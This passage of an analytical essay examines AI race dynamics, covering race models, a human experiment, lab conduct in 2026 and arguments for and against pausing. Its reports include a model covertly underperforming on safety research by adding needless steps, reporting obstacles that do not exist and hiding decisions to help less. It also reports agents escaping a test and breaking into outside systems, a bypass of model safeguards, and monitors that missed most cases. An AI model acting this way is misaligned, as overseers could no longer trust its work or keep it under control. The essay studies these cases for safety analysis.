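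They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Americans believed they were far behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. This example shows a country speeding up because it overestimated its rival, but it reveals little about precautions, since the number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of how carefully it builds them.

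The early work on the atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what more effort would achieve, and they spent heavily and kept their work secret. If the same pattern holds for AI, competition becomes more dangerous as developers get better at predicting what extra computing power will achieve.

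Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Their version seems to fit frontier AI better if several companies have systems near the frontier and any one of those systems could escape control.

### How a safety advance can raise the risk

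In these models, making safety easier to achieve always helps, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds an exception. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. Until a state masters the technology, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, they can settle into an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, neither uses the most powerful version until it has mastered the technology. So a research breakthrough that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would lead both states to stop being careful, and the total risk of disaster would rise. Further reductions would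 lower the total again, because the states would already be as reckless as they could be.

Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and it is a real objection to the idea that safety research is at worst harmless. But it applies only where fear is holding developers back. If they already deploy whatever they can build, each advance in safety lowers the risk. The objection is also weaker for bitter rivals, who will deploy dangerous systems anyway.

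Something like it may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic gave trusted organisations its Mythos model without the usual safeguards and sold the public a version with safeguards, called Fable 5. The safeguards made the wider release acceptable, but nobody has shown whether the total risk rose or fell as a result.

A high risk of failure encourages restraint here, as it does in the model of Roussel and colleagues, but slow precautions discourage restraint in Armstrong's race. A government that expects its rival to be reckless should therefore ask whether the rival believes the difficulty lies in a high risk of failure or in slow precautions.

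Fudenberg and Koh give another reason not to rely on safety research alone. If danger rises in proportion to capability's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can be developed.

Stafford and colleagues disagree with Armstrong about close races. In Armstrong's model, a race is most dangerous when the two leading teams are level. In Stafford's, a state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning can be more dangerous if it is desperate to avoid losing. It has to use technology it barely understands, whereas a state that has caught up can get the same performance more safely. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. The models differ mainly because a weaker team in Armstrong's can win only by outscoring the leader, while a hurried deployment in Stafford's might work. So widening the lead could make the race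 safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the rival gives up or becomes desperate.

### Cheaper computing power

Most race models leave out how much developers spend. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include it. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

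The exponents α and β measure how much extra computing power improves safety and performance, and A and B are constants. When the safety tax, θ, is high, each gain in performance makthe system much harder to keep safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 9 to 1). If it gets four times as much computing power and splits it in the same proportions as before, its performance doubles. Its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 93% if θ is 0.5, but falls to 82% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, making computing power more expensive increases safety if θ is greater than α/β, and reduces it otherwise.

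This model comes closer than the other race models to showing whether hard alignment is a reason for everyone to spend less. It is a reason if the difficulty of alignment grows faster than extra resources can offset. If alignment is expensive but doesn't get much harder as systems improve, a tax on chips would cut safety work along with everything else. Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems, and safety research may depend more on people and time than on chips.

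Their results on subsidies apply to the careful developer who wants to invest more. If one developer gets cheap enough computing power, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can make its system as safe as it likes. But a small subsidy can raise the risk when the safety tax is high, because the developer spends part of the subsidy on performance.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. In this model, a safety-conscious developer is one that is pessimistic about alignment, in that it believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more pessimistic than its competitors usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more pessimistic often makes a disaster more likely. A company that considers itself a little more careful than its competitors therefore can't assume that its own growth makes the world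 safer. These results come from solving the model numerically for particular values, and Jensen and colleagues say that they depend on how one defines safety-consciousness.

### How people play the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a simple race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Two players acted as rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, while safe development earned 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

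Whoever won or tied then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but the main analysis of 338 participants found practically no difference. This is odd, because in the researchers' model of the game the best opening move changes from unsafe to safe between those levels. People in the 10% group did choose unsafe development somewhat more often. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble didn't predict how they played.

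The rival's last move was a much better predictor of unsafe play. In one regression, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of unsafe play were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. But that result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

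Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they label the analyses exploratory. A new experiment designed to test the same patterns would provide much stronger evidence. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the race with frontier language models as players. The models adopted more extreme policies than people did, so they seem to be poor substitutes for human players here.

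For alignment, the bigger problem is that each player's risk-taking endangered only that player. In a shared catastrophe, careful players would also suffer from their rivals' mistakes, which might make caution seem pointless. But people might take fewer risks if their own mistakes could ruin someone else. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger. It does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness even when this endangers only themselves.

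### What companies have done

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for later models. One current tester called this reckless and said it was a time for more caution. Shorter tests aren't always worse, since automated tools can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a small upgrade needs less checking than a new kind of model. But someone doing the testing would presumably know if the tools had made up for the lost time.

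OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it reportedly broke this promise and disbanded the team in 2024. Jan Leike, the head of alignment, left after disagreeing with the leadership about safety. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites his complaint that safety had taken a back seat to new products.

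These episodes fit the race models, but they don't prove that competition was responsible. A company with no rivals might also grow impatient for revenue or decide that a research team wasn't producing much. Separating the causes would require comparing companies under more and less competitive pressure, which is hard because only a handful of companies build frontier systems.

Safety frameworks, in which companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, are better evidence about competition because some mention it. Miles Brundage pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies also revise these frameworks for other reasons. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as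 a critical risk. That change could reflect a different view of the danger as easily as pressure from rivals.

There are two arguments for such a clause. A company that keeps expensive safeguards while a reckless rival takes the market may lose its influence without making anyone safer. In a stag hunt, a promise to be careful as long as others are can also support mutual restraint, because each company knows that if it becomes careless, the others will stop being careful too.

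But if three companies have such clauses, and each has an independent 10% chance of relaxing its safeguards in a given year, there is a 27% chance that at least one does so and gives the others an excuse to follow. A company could also relax its safeguards because of a false rumour. The participants in the experiment saw exactly what their rival had done, but a lab has to guess what its competitors are doing with unreleased systems.

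Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, that in many cases companies have not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Customers and regulators can see internal use least, and a company would also use its strongest model internally to build the next one.

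### When safety pays

The strongest counterargument is that safety can help a company compete. If a developer can't show that its system is under control, banks and hospitals may refuse to buy it, or the government may keep it off the market. In that case, alignment research is part of building the product, and a company that neglects it will fall behind.

In Jensen and colleagues' formula, the safety tax θ would then be low or even negative. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was safe as well as capable.

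*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which unsafe developers risk being found out and losing their whole market. Suppose two careful companies split a market worth 100 equally, and each pays 5 for precautions, leaving each with 45. A company that skips precautions works 50% faster and takes 60% of the market, unless it is exposed. Skipping precautions is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 25%.

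A developer can lose business when a flaw in its model's safeguards is exposed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, which allowed it to search for weaknesses in software. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1, after it had built a better system for blocking attempts to bypass the safeguards. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

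A company that loses nearly three weeks of sales on its newest model has a strong reason to test its safeguards more thoroughly next time. Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and gave users no more help than other public models. If that is true, the penalty depended more on who got caught than on whose model was dangerous, which weakens the incentive to test.

Companies have also held models back without being ordered to. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes how, from April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest cybersecurity models to approved partners. Around 50 organisations used Anthropic's model, Mythos, to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. The restrictions are good evidence against the simplest models of an AI race, in which a company never gives up a sale for safety. But Anthropic didn't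 give up the whole market, and large organisations that get early access to a model may become loyal customers.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that weakening safety rules doesn't even make a country more competitive. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead a country gains by dropping its safeguards will be short-lived. He also says that clear rules attract investment, citing environmental standards, which he credits with creating Tesla and BYD.

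The first argument is stronger than the second. If moving faster gives a lead of only a few months, it is a poor reason to give up a safeguard. But the teams in Armstrong's model skimp most on safety when the gap between them is narrow, so rapid copying makes deregulation less useful but not necessarily less tempting. The problem with the car industry comparison is that buyers and inspectors can measure a car's exhaust emissions, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a model would behave differently if it were more capable.

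The same problem limits the other evidence that safety benefits companies commercially. The government acted on Fable 5 because of hacking, and the June 2 executive order covers models based on their cyber capability. The order requests up to 30 days of access before release, down from 90, and compliance is voluntary. Customers notice when a model invents a legal case or deletes a file, so companies compete to prevent such errors. Customers also notice that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charges about $0.87 for output that costs $30 from OpenAI's flagship model, but they have no estimate of the chance that either company will eventually lose control of its systems.

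How well outside pressure works depends on what kind of difficulty alignment presents. If failures grow gradually and show up in ordinary use, customers and regulators can punish careless companies early, and competition may speed up some safety work. But if a dangerous system behaves well until nobody can correct it, the chance of exposure before a catastrophe may be close to zero. Anthropic took months to discover that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's machine. Customers can't punish a failure that the developer hasn't noticed, and a company that spends heavily to prevent such failures will just look slower and more expensive to them than its rivals.

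## Whether alignment research needs more capable models

In the race models, capability and safety compete for the same money and chips. Many people at frontier labs think the two are much harder to separate, because nobody can learn to align powerful AI without powerful AI to work with. On this view, if alignment is hard, a careful developer should invest more in capability. This argument combines the claim that researchers need stronger models to study with the independent claim that stronger models can do much of the research themselves.

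### Stronger models to study

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but fairly present the case for studying more capable models. Researchers eventually have to align systems that match or exceed humans in many fields, and it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems will carry over. Anthropic's safety researchers seem to agree. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, a plan for the company's safety work, lists access to frontier technology as one of the main things that work depends on.

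Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued in 2023 against a pause in AI development, points to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they mostly wrote theory. Belrose thinks very little of that theory helped with the language models that came later.

Alignment research's need for capable models to study is a good argument for having some, but a weaker one for building the next. Researchers learned a great deal from the first general-purpose model, but they may learn less from the step between this year's models and next year's, especially while they can't explain the failures of this year's.

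A stronger model gives researchers new things to study partly because it has new flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, sometimes did poor work on safety research without saying so. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no sign of this problem, so nobody could have studied it before Astra existed, or would have needed to. Having new flaws to study therefore helps only if somebody was going to build such a model anyway.

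### The capability frontier and the safety range

In a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, a developer needs to keep its capability frontier within its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows the developer where the range ends, and capability restraint keeps the frontier from passing that limit.

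Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the rock is covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak torch to find the slime and a lamp that melts it. They also need to be able to stand still until the slime has melted.

Suppose the frontier is at level 10 and the safety range reaches level 12. The frontier rises by four levels a year and the range by three, so they meet after two years, at level 18. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, they still meet at level 18, but after only eight months. If AI triples the speed of safety research alone, the range rises by nine levels a year and the frontier never catches up. So using AI to do research removes the need for restraint only if it speeds up safety research considerably more than capability research.

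Carlsmith puts great weight on automating alignment research because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But in a later essay, he argues that time still matters even if AI does all the work, because at each stage the AI has to finish making the next system safe before someone builds it. He favors restraint at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer can realistically meet before moving on. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause during which researchers solve alignment for good.

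Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much of today's safety research depends on someone being able to stop development. Researchers test models for deception, audit them for hidden goals and forecast what future models will be able to do. If a developer can't risk stopping, it has little use for evidence that it should.

### Time at each level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make a simple point about speed. If racing doubles the pace of development, developers replace each generation of systems twice as quickly, and researchers have half as long to work with systems at any given level. In symbols:

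safety gained at a level = rate of safety progress × time spent at that level

If a lab spends 12 months at a given level of AI capability and makes 10 units of safety progress a month, it gains 120 units. If it advances capabilities twice as fast, it has only six months at that level and needs to make 20 units a month to gain as much. Moving faster helps only if it raises the rate of safety progress by a larger factor than it cuts the time.

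A model of a given ability is about equally useful to researchers whether it arrives in 2027 or 2028, so it is not obvious that a need for more capable models is a reason to build them sooner. If stronger models make safety research more productive, that is a reason to spend more of the available time at the higher levels of capability. The table illustrates this for a lab that passes through two stages before it builds dangerous systems. Safety work yields 1 unit a year in the early stage and 5 in the late stage, when AI can help.

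| Plan | Years in early stage | Years in late stage | Total safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Twice as fast throughout | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Hurry first, then slow down | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Slow down first, then hurry | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The strongest case for investing in capability is that a lab could hurry first and then slow down, which resembles Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and deploy it slowly. But the lab would have to slow down just when its models are most valuable and its rivals have most to gain by passing it. If it doesn't, it ends up with 6 units instead of the 12 it would have had at a steady pace. With these numbers, hurrying is worthwhile only if the lab has more than a 60% chance of slowing down.

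Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, mentions the strategy of getting as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stopping to do safety work. A lab following this strategy needs a reliable way to tell where the danger starts, but developers' own tests missed a good deal in 2026.

The best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that racing attracts money, some of which can fund safety research. Suppose a lab doubles its pace by using four times as much computing power, and its safety researchers keep their share of that power. If their speed rises in proportion, they work four times as fast for half as long, so they make twice as much progress at each level of capability. If their speed rises only with the square root of computing power, they gain nothing. They also gain nothing if their speed rises in proportion but competition halves their share.

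Some figures from 2026 suggest that safety work may be nearly keeping pace with capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If both figures held at one lab, human safety effort per level of capability would have fallen by about 11%. Each week of work would have to achieve 13% more to make up for it, which AI help might well provide. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two companies and measures effort, not results.

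### What AI has done as a researcher

METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing AI research. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems. So AI is clearly useful for research, but it is less clear that it helps with the parts of alignment research that limit progress.

At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*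 (2026). The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its agents still rarely did high-level planning this summer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Many evaluations over the past year have found that agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Much AI research is more open-ended. Researchers often can't tell at first whether an idea is working, and they have to backtrack or try something unconventional.

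AI as Normal Technology describes an experiment that tested agents on this kind of work, using two unpublished papers. The researchers gave agents each paper's main question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the original authors to review what the agents wrote. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor data. When criticized, they added caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But the agents also left more than half their budget for AI models unspent, which the reviewers' taste can't explain.

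AI therefore seems to speed up carrying out research more than deciding what to research. Much alignment work consists of carrying out research, such as running a model through hundreds of simulated scenarios. But an agent working on a better training method can see its score improve, whereas an agent working on alignment may not be able to tell whether it has made a model honest or taught it to hide its dishonesty. For now, AI probably helps capability research more than alignment research, which in Carlsmith's picture means that the capability frontier advances faster than the safety range expands.

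AI's contributions to alignment so far fit this. Models already help to train other models by criticising their answers, and OpenAI's agents help to implement its researchers' ideas. But when OpenAI asked staff where the main ideas behind its recent models came from, those working on safety monitoring credited every idea they named to people. Pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of building a model, said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding assistant, Codex. One of them said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections. Infobae also reports that one researcher had no confidence that humans would stay ahead in ideas for much longer. If that researcher is right, the case for using AI to solve alignment could become much stronger within a year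 or two.

Better ideas from more capable models won't necessarily be about alignment. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### When the AI researcher holds back

A lab that relies on AI for safety research has to trust that the AI is making a real effort. In August, some OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety projects, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress for days while using Astra on a project about sabotage by AI models, then progressed rapidly after switching to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

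OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November, tested the model Astra on pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. Excluding open refusals narrowed the gap from 6 percentage points to 5, and excluding every run in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt narrowed it to 0.75.

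In OpenAI's records of everyday use, 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capability tasks had reasoning in which the model Astra explicitly decided to help less without telling the user. The true rates could be higher, because OpenAI could count only the cases where Astra wrote the decision down.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, because safety researchers do things that look suspicious, such as training a model to evade monitoring in order to improve the monitors. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the performance gap grew by half when the researchers told Astra to be careful. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who took the discovery of the underperformance as a sign that it was time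 to back off.

Whatever the reason, Astra did about 60% more when it thought the work was for capability. If that held for all the AI labour at a lab, splitting effort equally between capability and safety research would move the frontier faster than the safety range. A lab that knew about the gap could correct for it by giving safety projects more computing power or a different model. The greater danger is that researchers don't know about the gap and give up on a good idea because the model put too little effort into testing it. Monitoring may not reveal the problem, since OpenAI's monitors missed most of the cases that its staff noticed.

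### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose argues that engineers get complex systems right by trying them and correcting what goes wrong. A pause on more capable models would interrupt this process, because researchers would have only GPT-4 and weaker models to study, and Belrose thought they could already align those pretty well. Alignment researchers also have unusually good tools, since they can read and change every number inside a neural network and training adjusts those numbers directly, which nobody can do to a human brain. Belrose also expects that a pause would in practice cover only some countries and drive research underground or to places with weaker safety rules.

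This argument's claim that researchers would run out of problems looks much weaker in 2026, whether or not it was true of GPT-4. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project and Astra concealed how little it was doing, so researchers limited to models at this level would still have many problems to correct.

Astra gives mixed support to the point about tools. OpenAI's researchers isolated the changes that one set of training data had made to the model's weights and subtracted them from the finished model. Its work on safety tasks improved and the gap disappeared. Nobody could do that to a human employee who was putting in too little effort. But the researchers still couldn't establish what had caused the problem, even with complete access to the model and its training history.

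Belrose's emphasis on feedback also counts against racing. If researchers need time to observe and correct each generation before the next one arrives, doubling the pace harms that process too. Belrose thinks sudden leaps in capability cause almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment. That supports steady progress, which a racing developer can't promise either.

OpenAI tried a very short pause in training after its agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company stopped some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until August 28 while it improved its security, monitoring and alignment training. The time its researchers spent on safety grew faster after the incident. Safety work can therefore continue while training is stopped, but a few weeks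 is too short to tell whether researchers would run out of useful things to do after several years.

Some pessimists about alignment don't want AI to do the research at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares would use a pause to make humans more intelligent and have those humans work on alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, and doubts that a pause could last that long. He adds that the enhanced researchers might still have to experiment on real AI systems.

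### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

Belrose's other main worry is that a pause would create an overhang, a build-up of unused computing power. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued while governments banned the training of larger models, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. If governments then lifted the ban overnight, they could cause the kind of leap that Belrose fears.

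AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training would cause rapid progress later only if the limits ended suddenly or developers got round them, and only if progress could catch up with where it would have been without limits. A government could prevent a sudden end by raising the limit in steps, although Belrose doubts that real governments would manage this well.

Catching up after a pause may also be harder than expected. AI developers buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a pause that cut their demand would probably slow chip improvement too. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no similar jumps in the history of other technologies. This is somewhat reassuring, but there are few comparable cases, because governments have seldom banned the use of a technology while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper.

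Better algorithms could be a bigger problem than better chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over a five-year pause, that rate would have the same effect as multiplying computing power by 180, while cheaper chips would multiply it by 4. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than they can find a team of researchers working on better algorithms.

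A pause can still help even if progress jumps afterwards. Suppose a pause adds a year of safety work now, and the faster progress that follows removes six months of later work. If a month of safety work is twice as valuable later, the pause breaks even. If it is five times as valuable, as in the earlier table, the pause does more harm than good. A pause that starts late enough to add one of the more valuable years is still worthwhile after losing six months. Grace complains that people tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

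### Access without building

Safety researchers need to work with capable models, but their employers don't have to build them. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't train frontier models, yet its tests exposed one of the most serious alignment failures of 2026. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI says such work helps ensure that each lab's models are tested in new and challenging scenarios.

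Some research requires more access than the ability to send a model questions. OpenAI learned that Astra's gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. To discover this kind of change, outsiders would need saved versions of the model from different points in its training, which companies guard closely. Even with unusually deep access to Anthropic, METR could not publish all its findings, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might limit further acceleration.

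Still, if alignment researchers need frontier models, they need a few they can share, not one from every company. Having more than one is useful because different training methods produce different faults. For example, the rates at which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked outsiders in simulation moved in opposite directions over the past year. But a fifth company that builds a frontier model for its own safety team to study adds much less to what is known than the first did, and it adds another competitor to the race.

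Giving researchers access to existing models also costs much less than building more capable ones. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the company's list prices. At that rate, agents for 1,000 outside safety researchers would cost $600 million over 250 working days, less than a thousandth of the $828 billion that the five largest American investors expect to spend on capital goods this year. A government that thinks alignment is hard could pay for that access without asking anyone to build a more capable model.

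OpenAI doesn't know exactly why Astra held back, and nobody knows how much of the newest Claude models' good behaviour depends on recognising a test. Researchers can work on both questions with existing models. They may eventually learn all they can from those models, and the case for building a stronger one would then be much better.

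## What the choice looks like for a lab and for a state

A lab that spends another year studying its existing models has to expect its competitors to spend that year building new ones. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow the race on their own. American officials often reason the same way about China.

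### If we stop, others will build it anyway

According to the replacement argument, a lab that stops building frontier AI achieves nothing, because its competitors will do the same work. No leading lab has stopped for long enough to show how far total progress would fall. A rough estimate requires the lab's share of progress and the proportion of its work that others would take over.

Suppose four labs contribute equally to AI progress and one of them closes. Its staff, customers and chips would mostly go to the other three. If those three made up 80% of the missing work, progress would slow by 5%, and a system that was two years away would arrive five or six weeks late. If they made up only half, progress would slow by 12.5% and the delay would be about three and a half months.

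If the leading lab stops and its rivals carry on as before, the frontier stands still only until they catch up, so the size of its lead gives another estimate of the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, one American lab could delay the frontier by a few months, and all of them together by up to a year. The delay would be longer if the rivals relied on copying the leader, and shorter if the leader's investors and engineers moved to them.

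A few months can still matter. On Tan's curve, three more months of safety work after the first two years cut failure risk by about 4 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.5, but by only half a point at 0.02. The rivals would have to use the time for safety work, and a lab that has left the industry can't make them do that.

The replacement argument also applies to the benefits of AI. If competitors would do 80% of a lab's work anyway, they would deliver most of its medical advances too, so a lab can't consistently claim that its exit would leave the danger unchanged but deprive the world of major benefits. Every lab can also make the same argument at once. In the example, any one of the four labs would cut progress by 5% if it left alone, but if all four left, nobody would remain to replace them. The argument may be right about what one lab can do alone, and if so, it is a reason to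 seek a joint slowdown.

A lab that stops may also lose influence over how others build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

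Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a lab can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic is drawing its competitors towards superintelligence as well as better habits. One recent case supports both sides. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. But Mowshowitz says the labs have not delivered full access, partly to protect trade secrets. A lab three months behind can probably still attract good researchers and get a hearing from governments, while one three years behind probably can't. So the argument from influence supports staying near the frontier much better than it supports leading.

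Investors limit how long a lab can wait. Suppose a lab has revenue of $40 billion a year, costs of $50 billion and $30 billion in the bank. It can continue for three years. If it releases nothing new and loses half its sales to better models, its yearly loss rises to $30 billion and the money lasts one year. Cutting $15 billion a year from its training budget would make the money last two years.

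Anthropic went public in November 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company had been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and argues that companies competing for market share and investors' cash should not set the pace. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The shares rose 5% that day. Investors evidently didn't mind a short delay, but one day's trading in a new stock is weak evidence of how they would react to a long one.

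### What the labs asked for in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down immediately. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Mutual restraint is fragile without such knowledge, even among labs that all see the danger.

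Amodei signed, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not. In an interview published the same day, Altman said that developers might have to pace AI, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). He added that this must not feel like collusion or regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, but critics made both charges within months.

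*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, explains why Amodei now wants to slow down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He considers today's models a "gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He told CBS News (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*) that the probability of something bad happening is very low if companies build in the right way and very high if they don't. In the terms used earlier, Amodei thinks alignment is moderately hard, the case where a short delay helps most.

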